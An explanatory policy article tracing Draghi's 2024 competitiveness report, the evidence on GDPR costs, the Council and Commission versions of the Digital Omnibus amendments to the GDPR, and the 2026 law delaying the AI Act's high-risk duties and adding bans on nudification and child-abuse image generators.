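# The Draghi report, the Digital Omnibus and the EU's move to simplify the GDPR and the AI Act

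## What Draghi's report said about data protection and AI rules

The European Union regulates personal data mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and artificial intelligence through the AI Act, which became law in 2024. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, published a report on why the European economy was falling behind the United States and China. He named both laws among the obstacles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending them, and the quality of Draghi's evidence has been part of the debate since then.

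### The two laws and how the EU changes them

The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU, including organisations based elsewhere. Each use of the data needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the organisation that the person's rights do not outweigh. Organisations may collect only the data they need and may not use it for an unrelated purpose. Stricter rules protect special-category data, such as data on health, ethnicity, political views or sexual orientation. People can see what an organisation holds about them, correct it or ask for its deletion. Organisations must report breaches quickly, and fines can reach 4% of global revenue, as the newsletter Silicon Continent notes. National data protection authorities enforce the law.

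The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are either used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, and they have more of them if training uses more than a set amount of computing power. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The first high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026.

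The Commission, the EU's executive, must propose a bill before either law can be changed. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend the bill and must agree on a single text, usually in three-way talks with the Commission called trilogues. Draghi put the average time from proposal to signature at 19 months. The result may be a regulation, which applies directly in every country, as the GDPR and the AI Act do, or a directive, which each country writes into its own law. An omnibus is a single bill that amends several existing laws. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the title of the November 2025 data bill lists seven laws to amend and four to repeal.

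### Where the GDPR stands in Draghi's diagnosis

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked Draghi to write the report in 2023. In *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* (2025), given at a conference on the report's first anniversary, she recalled that he wanted to produce a roadmap for action rather than another academic paper. The result, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), has two parts. Part A is a condensed strategy of 65 pages, by the count of the Brussels think tank CEPS. Part B is more than 300 pages long and covers ten sectors, from energy to transport, and five policies that cut across them: innovation, skills, investment, competition and governance.

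Data protection is a small part of Draghi's report. The opening chapter of Part A, which sets out his full diagnosis, does not mention the GDPR. It begins with productivity, which explains about 70% of the gap in income per head between the EU and the US, and traces the EU's weakness to its failure to build a technology sector. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones and four to five times as much for natural gas. Draghi cites an estimate that remaining trade barriers between member states cost around 10% of potential GDP. Investment would have to rise by about 5 percentage points of GDP, which HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness* puts at €750–800 billion a year. Finance is also short, with 5% of the world's venture capital funds raised in the EU, against 52% in the US.

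Draghi's report puts more emphasis on regulation as a whole than on the GDPR. More than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and 55% of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) name regulatory obstacles and paperwork as their greatest challenge. For the GDPR, Draghi gives costs per firm but no figure for the whole economy. He concedes that nobody has a good way to compare the total burden of regulation in the EU with that in other regions.

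Draghi's report makes its case against the EU's digital rules in a single paragraph of Part A. It says the EU has around 100 laws focused on technology, citing a factsheet by the think tank Bruegel, and over 270 regulators "active in digital networks". Many of the laws are precautionary and prescribe how companies must behave before any harm has occurred. Draghi's example is the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models, which some leading models had already passed. He also argues that limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it harder to build large data sets for training AI. American companies can assemble such data sets privately, and China can use its central institutions. As a result, Draghi argues, only larger companies, which are often not European, can afford to comply, and young technology firms may decide to stay out of the EU altogether.

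The figure of 270 counts regulators with some role in digital networks and does not mean that 270 offices police personal data. Part B gives it in the section on telecoms, among complaints about divergent national rules on cybersecurity, wiretapping and emergency calls. The report gives no number or study to support its claim about training sets.

In Part B's chapter on governance, Draghi uses the GDPR as one of three case studies of burdensome EU law, alongside sustainability reporting and packaging waste. The GDPR lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas. For example, the age at which children can consent to the use of their personal data ranges from 13 in Belgium and Sweden to 16 in Germany and Ireland. National authorities enforce the law unevenly, and some countries have several authorities (Germany has 16). Draghi calls part of this "gold-plating", which means that national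 governments add requirements to those of EU law. The term only partly fits the GDPR, because the EU's own legislators wrote the 15 areas into the text. In December 2023 national ministers resisted further harmonisation.

Draghi puts the cost of GDPR compliance at up to €500,000 for an SME and up to €10 million for a large organisation. The €10 million figure rests on a survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited in a footnote, in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million. The same footnote cites two other estimates of about €1.3 million per company, both from 2017, before the GDPR applied. These figures are largely what companies expected to spend. Draghi adds that SMEs get only a few exemptions, such as lighter record-keeping for firms with fewer than 250 employees.

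The Draghi report says little about the overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act, although the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) singles it out as the report's example of excessive burden. Draghi calls the ambitions of both laws commendable but warns that their complexity and possible inconsistencies could shut European companies out of early AI innovation and burden researchers. He refers to the governance chapter for details, but its pages on simplifying rules do not name any provision where the two laws collide. Real cases are easy to find. For example, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers may have to carry out one impact assessment under the GDPR and another, on fundamental rights, under the AI Act.

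His recommendations are mostly about how the EU applies and maintains its rules:

- Member states should apply the GDPR in a harmonised and simplified way, with simpler rules for SMEs, and the EU should remove overlaps with the AI Act.
- National "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, should follow common rules, and the EU should review its main AI laws regularly, for example every three years.
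- Governments should not be able to add their own data protection requirements for EU cloud services on top of the GDPR and the AI Act.
- A Commission vice-president for simplification should oversee a review of all existing EU law, lasting at least six months, at the start of each Commission's term.
- The EU should carry out the cut of 25% in reporting duties that it had already announced, and go up to 50% for SMEs.

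None of these proposals names a GDPR article to rewrite, and none would redefine personal data or loosen the legal grounds for using it.

### The speech of September 2025

Draghi went further a year later, in a speech at the anniversary conference in Brussels on 16 September 2025. In the published text, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he described a "radical simplification of GDPR", covering both the law itself and national gold-plating, as one of the clearest demands of European companies. He plainly shared that demand, since he complained that the only changes proposed were lighter record-keeping and an extension of SME exemptions to somewhat larger firms. The press and specialists took the speech as a call for reform. *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech* (Markeviciute, 2025) listed deeper GDPR reform among the main points. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Draghi Dilemma*,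 the legal scholar Christopher Kuner accepted the criticism of fragmentation but wanted targeted changes based on evidence, and pointed out that the Commission's own 2024 evaluation of the GDPR had not called for large-scale reform.

Draghi gave his own view of the AI Act. He said that the first rules, including the bans, had been introduced without major complications and that codes of practice had clarified what developers must do. He wanted the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, to be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". More broadly, he wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks. His 2024 recommendations on AI had not included a pause.

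Draghi also said in the speech that training AI takes vast amounts of public web data, and that legal uncertainty over its use causes costly delays. In a claim that has been widely repeated, he said research confirmed this by showing that the GDPR had made data "about 20%" more expensive for European companies than for their American competitors. He named no study, but the likely source is a working paper that his report had already cited for other figures, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues. Its abstract of February 2024 puts the average rise in the cost of data at 20%. A footnote in Part B cites the same paper for "cost increases" of up to 24% in software and 18% in manufacturing and services, without saying there that these are increases in the cost of data.

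The figure comes from a respectable source, but it does not support the sentence before it. The paper is about how much data firms store and process in the cloud, not whether developers may lawfully train models on public web pages. A 20% rise in the cost of storing and processing data is no evidence that this legal question causes delays. The law firm Slaughter and May nonetheless repeated the number as fact, writing that data costs EU firms 20% more than their US peers because of the GDPR alone.

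### What the studies measured

Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare how cloud use changed at EU firms and similar US firms after the GDPR, a method known as difference-in-differences. The change at US firms served as an estimate of what would have happened in Europe without the law. EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than that estimate. A chart in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, shows the decline still deepening seven quarters after the GDPR took effect. One weakness is that the GDPR also binds US firms with customers in the EU. If some of those were in the comparison group and cut back too, the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

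The 20% is an estimate from a model in which firms combine data and computation. The researchers used the model to calculate how much more expensive data must have become to explain the cuts they observed. In slides on the paper, Jiménez Hernández describes the result as a wedge between what one more unit of data adds to a firm's output and the price of that unit. The slides list the burdens that the GDPR places on firms that hold data: security measures, deletion requests, record-keeping and the threat of large penalties.

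What this means for a firm's total costs depends on how much of them goes on data. Take an invented company that spends €100 million a year, €1 million of it on data. If data becomes 20% dearer and the company goes on using the same amount, its data bill rises to €1.2 million and its total costs to €100.2 million, an increase of 0.2%. As a rule of thumb:

rise in total cost ≈ rise in the cost of data × data's share of total cost = 20% × 1% = 0.2%

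The paper's estimate is of the same order. In one version of the abstract, Demirer and colleagues give the 20% alongside a rise of only 0.1–0.5% in overall production costs. By the rule above, that range corresponds to firms that spend 0.5% to 2.5% of their budget on data. The current abstract gives 22% and 0.1–0.6%. They say the total is small because data plays a small part in production compared with computation. Draghi's report cites a version dated February 2024. The abstract from that month gave the 20% without any range for total costs, which may be why the 20% came to be quoted without the smaller figure.

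A low average can hide firms that depend heavily on data. If data made up a quarter of an AI start-up's costs, the same 20% increase in data costs would raise its total costs by 5%, which could harm the business. The average therefore does not refute Draghi's concern about AI start-ups, but it does show that neither the 20% nor the 24% in his footnote is the amount by which the GDPR raised European businesses' total costs.

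Other participants in this debate regularly cite three other studies that Draghi's passages on the GDPR do not mention. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the available apps left the Google Play store because of the GDPR, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found 26.1% fewer venture deals in the EU relative to the US. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside vendors, which provide services such as advertising and audience measurement, by 15%. Concentration among these vendors rose by 17%, though part of this effect faded within the year.

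The last result bears directly on Draghi's claim that compliance favours large companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) also supports the claim, reporting that profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average for all firms in the sample, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The claim about company size is the best-supported part of Draghi's argument. The link from data rules to AI training sets has the least support, because none of these studies measures AI training.

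Critics object, with good reason, that the research counts costs and leaves out what people gain from privacy. The GDPR requires firms to collect no more data than they need, so a 26% fall in storage is partly an intended effect of the law, and users may be better off without some of the apps that disappeared. The Silicon Continent piece sets out the costs to firms, but its author first says that he welcomed the rules as a consumer. The Centre for European Reform, drawing on a review by the Swedish National Board of Trade, reports that the GDPR can raise consumers' trust in digital markets, but also that profit margins at data-intensive firms fell after it was introduced. One can fairly reply to the critics that a law can be worth having and still cost more than it needs to. Showing this for the GDPR would require finding a cheaper rule that protects people equally well, which the four studies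 do not attempt. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) similarly argues that the Commission's work lacked a rigorous analysis of what cutting the burden would do.

The evidence is also too old to show much about the effects in 2026. The studies of apps, venture deals and web vendors cover the months or first few years after May 2018, when companies were hiring lawyers, rewriting contracts and guessing how strict the authorities would be. Some of those costs were one-time. The partial recovery in the vendor market suggests that early figures can overstate the lasting effect, whereas the cloud records suggest they can understate it, because the gap was still widening almost two years on.

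Uneven enforcement may also account for part of the burden, as Draghi argues. If two national authorities read the same article differently, shortening it will not necessarily help companies, but better coordination between the authorities might. However, the 15 areas of national discretion are written into the law, and only legislators can remove them. The studies cannot separate the effects of the law's wording from those of its enforcement, because they compare Europe before and after the GDPR as a whole.

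The bank Citi funded *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*. Sida Peng, one of the cloud study's four authors, has a page at Microsoft Research. Amazon sponsored a 2025 report by Decarolis and Firullo, *Unlocking growth*, which finds that a decade of European data regulation has delivered mixed results at best. Funding is a reason to check a result rather than discard it, and the Citi-funded finding on small firms agrees with what Johnson and colleagues saw among web vendors. According to a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, the Amazon-sponsored report prefers incremental improvements, beginning with more consistent interpretation and enforcement under the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. That is less than the radical simplification Draghi called for in his speech. But if he is right that compliance weighs most on smaller rivals, a company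 of Amazon's size has no pressing need for anything more radical.

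## The proposed changes to the GDPR

In his 2024 report, Draghi asked member states to apply the GDPR more uniformly but did not propose changing its core concepts. The data omnibus would go further by narrowing the definition of personal data, naming a legal ground for developing AI and relaxing several duties that organisations owe to individuals. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, calls the GDPR amendments the most far-reaching part of the November 2025 package. It also reports that the Commission expected the whole package to save at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs, or around €5 billion by 2029.

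The member states agreed their own version on 21 October 2026, which is the Council's position, or "mandate", for the trilogues. These cannot begin until Parliament has a position too, probably in February 2027. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. The German government had wanted the Commission to assess the effects first and, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

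### The definition of personal data

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR does not apply to information that is not personal. Lawyers have long disagreed about pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and somebody keeps a key linking the two. Some argue that such data stay personal for everyone as long as the key exists, while others argue that they are personal only for those who have a realistic way of identifying the person.

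The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. They took their complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

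The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal for every holder. If a recipient cannot realistically identify anyone, the data may fall outside the law for that recipient. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments. The Court also said that if data are passed to a third party who can reasonably identify the people, the data count as personal both for the transfer and for whatever the third party does with them.

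The Commission said it was writing this ruling into the GDPR. Under its text, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The accompanying recital (an explanatory passage), which the Council of the EU (2026) reproduced in a collection of member states' comments, makes such data personal only for "those third parties who have such means at their disposal". A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission use implementing acts, which do not go through the full legislative procedure, to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

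Supporters say this would spare companies pointless compliance when several handle the same data but only one can identify the people in it. A company that holds only codes can hardly answer a named person's request to see their file. Lighter rules would also give companies a reason to remove names from their data. Critics reply that protection would then depend on the technical abilities of whoever holds the data, and that people could not tell which holders have obligations to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that legislators should not change the definition of personal data under any circumstances, since it determines whether the GDPR applies at all.

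The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sided with the critics in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that the changes conflicted with the Court's rulings and would greatly reduce the amount of information the GDPR protects (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the two bodies wanted the law to state what personal data is "instead of what it is not". They also opposed letting the Commission decide by implementing act where the GDPR stops applying.

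The regulators are more convincing than the Commission on later recipients. The Court treated a transfer to someone who can identify people as a transfer of personal data, but under the Commission's text the GDPR would not apply to the sender. The regulators' case is weaker against the Commission's basic rule that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, because the Court accepted this.

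The Council's first draft, in February 2026, removed both the new definition and the Commission's power to set criteria. Austria welcomed this, while Sweden wanted to keep working on an updated definition. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that what was left of the reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, which do not bind companies and courts as the articles of a law do. This complaint is now partly out of date, because a new draft in September put a rule on pseudonymised data back into the text, as *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported.

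That rule is now Article 25a of the mandate. Pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person. If the third party passes the data to someone who can, it is processing personal data. A company that processes data on another organisation's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR. The EDPB, rather than the Commission, is to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

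### A worked example

Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI company, which uses them to train a diagnostic model for its own business. The company has no key and no other data with which to identify anyone. Under all three versions of the law, the records remain personal data for the hospital. It needs a legal ground and an exception for health data before it may share them, and it has to tell patients who will receive them. What the company owes the patients depends on the version:

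- **Current law:** After *EDPS v SRB*, the company probably owes them nothing under the GDPR, but this depends on the facts, and a national authority may disagree. If the authority decides that the company could realistically identify patients, the company needs its own legal ground and an exception for health data. It must also secure the records and, with some exceptions, inform the patients. If it sells the records to an insurer that can match them to its customers, the sale is a transfer of personal data.
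- **The Commission's text:** The company owes them nothing as long as it cannot identify them itself. Selling the records to the insurer would not change that. Only the insurer would have duties under the GDPR.
- **The Council's text:** The company owes them nothing while it keeps the records to itself. The sale to the insurer would fall under the GDPR. If the company were analysing the records for the hospital instead of for its own business, the GDPR would bind it throughout.

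For a company that trains its own model and shares the records with nobody, the Council's text therefore has the same result as the Commission's, even though it does not change the definition. Rudl describes the definition as unchanged only on the surface. The Council has, however, closed the gap over later recipients, which was the clearest conflict with the Court's ruling.

### Training AI on personal data

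Developers who collect text and images from the web also collect information about millions of people. Asking everyone for consent is impractical, and anyone who consents can later withdraw it. Most developers therefore rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. A company must show that it needs the data and weigh its interest against people's rights. The EDPB accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can cover AI models, but each case still needs its own assessment.

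The Commission proposed a new Article 88c confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop and operate AI systems and models. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data they use. They would also have to limit the data they select, protect people against disclosure of data that the model retains, and give them an unconditional right to object.

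The argument for the article is that it would provide legal certainty. A company cannot plan a single product for the whole EU if one national authority accepts legitimate interest for a training run and another rejects it. The AI industry group EAIF (2026) welcomes the article as a clarification. The article could help smaller developers most, since they can least afford a dispute with several authorities at once.

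Digital rights groups see the provision as a general way to avoid asking for consent. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the lawyer Max Schrems's Austrian privacy group, warns that the Council's version would let AI companies use people's data without asking them, even if they have never used the companies' products or the chats and posts are decades old. The group adds that the main winners would be American companies that already hold large amounts of European data, since most European companies lack the data and capital to compete. If so, the provision would do little for the young European firms that Draghi had in mind.

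Other lawyers doubt that Article 88c would achieve much. Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote that the Commission's proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). One issue is that a company would first have to work out whether it is developing or operating AI, which is hard to say of ordinary software with one AI feature. According to beck-live's *Digital Omnibus*, Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers conclude that the article essentially confirms existing law and does not solve companies' main problems.

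Whether the provision is a huge loophole or a restatement of existing law depends on whether companies' interests must still be weighed against those of the people whose data they use. noyb claims that companies' interests would automatically prevail, but Cornelißen points out that the weighing is part of Article 6(1)(f) and so survives in the Council's text. Sens and Sievers are therefore closer to the legal position when they describe the provision as a restatement. Mentioning AI training explicitly in the law might still make authorities and courts more willing to accept it, which is presumably why industry wants the provision.

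The Council's April draft rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the rejection as final. The September draft restored the provision, which became Article 88bis in the mandate. The Council added that protective measures and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

This addition changes little. noyb objects that the safeguards in the new article already apply, which is correct for processing based on legitimate interest. The right to object in Article 21 is also weaker than the unconditional right in the Commission's text, because people must give reasons related to their own situation and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Council's text could therefore give people less control over AI training than the Commission's. The Council also wants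 the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies.

Legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify using special-category data. Article 9 bans their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A data set drawn from the web will almost certainly contain posts about somebody's illness or religion, even if the developer never looked for them. The Commission proposed an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for such incidental data. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting them and delete any they found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

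Without an exception, a strict reading of Article 9 could make almost any large web data set unlawful. But the proposed exception leaves much to the developer's judgement, and Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė conclude that clear safeguards, audits and capable supervisors would become more important. The Council kept the exception but limited it to data that enter a training set incidentally. According to Cornelißen, a developer could keep such data only if deleting them was technically impossible, a stricter condition than disproportionate effort.

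### Access requests, automated decisions and breaches

Under Article 12(5), an organisation can refuse a person's request for a copy of their data, or charge a fee, if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to extend this to people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers complain, for instance, that dismissed staff use access requests to gather material for a lawsuit.

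The change would narrow an established legal right. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even if he wanted them for a malpractice claim. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė also report warnings that the right of access helps people hold organisations to account, in areas such as employment and research, and that companies would have to guess why people were making requests. The Council supports making it easier to refuse "unfounded or excessive" requests, but how far this goes is unclear from its press release.

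Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract. The Commission proposed that a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. An online lender could then refuse a loan automatically without having to explain why no employee could have reviewed the application. This would make compliance simpler for lenders, but the word "necessary" would lose much of its meaning. The Council's first draft left the change out, as EDRi noted with approval in *The Digital Omnibus*. The summary of the October mandate in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) does not list the change either.

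Organisations must currently report a data breach to their national authority within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission proposed requiring them to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and giving them 96 hours to do so. An employer that emails a staff phone list to the wrong supplier might have to report this today but not under the proposal. Authorities would receive fewer trivial reports but depend more on companies' judgement of the risk. Companies would still have to record every breach for the authority to inspect.

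The Council accepted the new threshold and deadline but not the Commission's plan for a single EU reporting portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies may have to report one cyberattack under several EU laws, and the portal would receive all of those reports. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė report doubts about the portal's funding and about how much it would help while each law has its own thresholds and definitions. The Council prefers one entry point in each country, with common provisions on cross-border incidents. This would still spare a company in one country from reporting the same attack several times, but a company active in ten countries would gain less than from a single portal.

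### Cookie banners

Websites show cookie banners because the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before they store or read information on a user's device, unless this is technically necessary to transmit a message or provide a service the user has asked for. The Commission proposed moving this rule into the GDPR where personal data are involved, with a longer list of exceptions. Users would be able to refuse with one click, and websites would then have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose.

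More ambitiously, the proposal would have let users set their preferences once, for example in their browser, and required websites to respect them. Large browser makers would have had four years to build in the signal that conveys these preferences. Rudl reports that this was the only point in the bill that civil society welcomed. EAIF wanted the browser signal to be one option rather than an obligation. Germany and France warned of damage to the European economy. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė caution that the result would depend heavily on how browsers and platforms designed the settings. The Commission had exempted media companies from the duty to respect the signals, which could distort competition and make enforcement harder.

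The Council struck out both the browser signals and the move into the GDPR. It kept the one-click refusal and shortened the waiting period to four months. Germany had argued for three. Under the mandate, websites would need no consent to:

- count their own visitors, if the figures are anonymous and aggregated and nobody uses them for another purpose
- keep the service or the user's device secure
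- measure advertising that matches only the content on the page, without profiling.

A newspaper or shop with simple visitor statistics could drop its consent banner, while tracking across several websites would still require consent. Because the rule stays in a directive, each member state would have 24 months to write it into national law. These national laws and the separate entry points for breach reports leave room for the national differences that Draghi criticised. The Commission's proposal would have harmonised both areas more.

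### What the regulators welcomed

The EDPB and EDPS supported parts of the bill. According to MediaLaws' *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion*, they welcomed changes that could increase harmonisation, including those on scientific research and a new exception for special-category data. They also supported the higher threshold and longer deadline for breach reports. On research, the Council backs a principles-based definition and targeted exemptions from some duties.

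Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, a review of September 2026, likewise finds genuine simplification in a small number of the Commission's provisions and expects a larger number to work against the bill's own aims. The main differences between the Commission's proposal and the Council's mandate are:

| Provision | Commission proposal | Council mandate |
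|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data (Article 4) | Not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person | Definition unchanged; similar rule for pseudonymised data in Article 25a, but passing them to someone who can identify the person falls under the GDPR |
| Criteria for pseudonymised data | Set by the Commission (Article 41a) | Explained by the EDPB |
| AI development and operation | Legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object (Article 88c) | Legitimate interest, with the existing right to object (Article 88bis) |
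| Special-category data left in training sets (Article 9) | Exception, with a duty to delete or shield the data | Exception kept for incidental data, with added safeguards |
| Access requests (Article 12) | Refusal or fee if the purpose is not data protection | Easier refusal of unfounded or excessive requests |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Allowed for a contract even if a human could decide | Change dropped in the first draft and absent from the October summary |
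| Breach reports (Article 33) | High risk only; 96 hours; one EU portal | High risk only; 96 hours; national entry points |
| Cookie consent | Moved into the GDPR; no new request for six months | Stays in the ePrivacy Directive; no new request for four months |
| Browser-level preferences | Binding on websites | Deleted |

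## The delay and amendment of the AI Act

The AI omnibus moved much faster than the data omnibus because it had a deadline. Duties for the first high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and only a new law in force by then could stop them. The Commission proposed the bill on 19 November 2025. The Council and the European Parliament (2026) each adopted a negotiating position, Parliament's on 26 March, and they reached a deal on 7 May. The Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records that the member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The bill took less than eight months from proposal to signature, compared with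 the 19-month average Draghi had reported.

### Why the Commission wanted a delay

The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving an acceptable error rate or a test. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into procedures that engineers can follow. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. Without a standard, the company has to devise its own method, which an authority may later reject.

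These standards were late. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) also reported that guidance was missing and that member states had been slow to name their supervisory authorities and the bodies that certify systems. It argued that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation, and estimated that the whole bill could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical and there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. The second claim is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council chose a different form of delay within months.

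### From a movable start to fixed dates

The AI Act lists the sensitive uses in Annex III and the laws on regulated products in Annex I. The Commission wanted the start date for both groups to depend on the standards:

1. Standards would become available, or substitutes such as Commission guidelines.
2. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that this support was adequate.
3. The duties would start six months after the decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems.
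4. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

For Annex III systems, the rule was therefore:

start date = the earlier of (confirmation + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Companies would have known the latest possible start date but not the actual one, and might have had only six months' notice. The EDPB and EDPS asked in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, whether such a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty. Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and turned the two backstops into fixed start dates.

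Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Its duties would start as follows:

- **Original AI Act:** 2 August 2026.
- **Commission's proposal:** If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 March 2027, the duties would have started on 1 September 2027, 13 months later than planned. If it had confirmed them on 1 October 2027, six months would have run into April 2028, so the backstop of 2 December 2027 would have applied.
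- **Adopted law:** 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, whatever happens to the standards.

The fixed date is easier to plan for, but it rules out an earlier start. Under the Commission's version, confirmation in March 2027 would have given job applicants the AI Act's protection three months sooner. The fixed date also applies if the standards are still missing in December 2027, unless the EU legislates again. The recitals only urge the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

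For some systems the delay could become a permanent exemption. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover systems that were on the market before the start date unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start date exempts more systems. If the recruitment company releases a product in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model to new customers without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies update most software often, which limits the exemption, but how much depends on which updates the authorities regard as significant. The Commission overlooked the additional exempt systems when it said that the bill kept the Act's scope and requirements and so would not alter its impact on fundamental rights.

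### What moved and what did not

*EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a comparison of the texts by the law firm William Fry, reproduces the original timetable. The table compares the main dates with those in the adopted law.

| Rules | Original start | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
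| Marking of synthetic content by new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on making intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
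| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty requires developers of generative AI to ensure that machines can detect its output as artificial. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems until 2 February 2027 to comply, but Parliament and the Council shortened this grace period from six months to four. The AI Act's other rules due to start on 2 August 2026 went ahead, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot.

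### Two new bans

Parliament and the Council also added two bans to the AI Act that the Commission had not proposed. The first covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The recitals refer to the spread of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people.

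A developer breaks the law by offering a system intended for either purpose. It can also do so by offering a general image generator without reasonable safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes. Possible safeguards include filters, training the model to refuse, and a procedure for handling abuse reports. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the banned purpose. A designer who makes furniture catalogues with a poorly protected generator does not break the law, although the generator's developer may.

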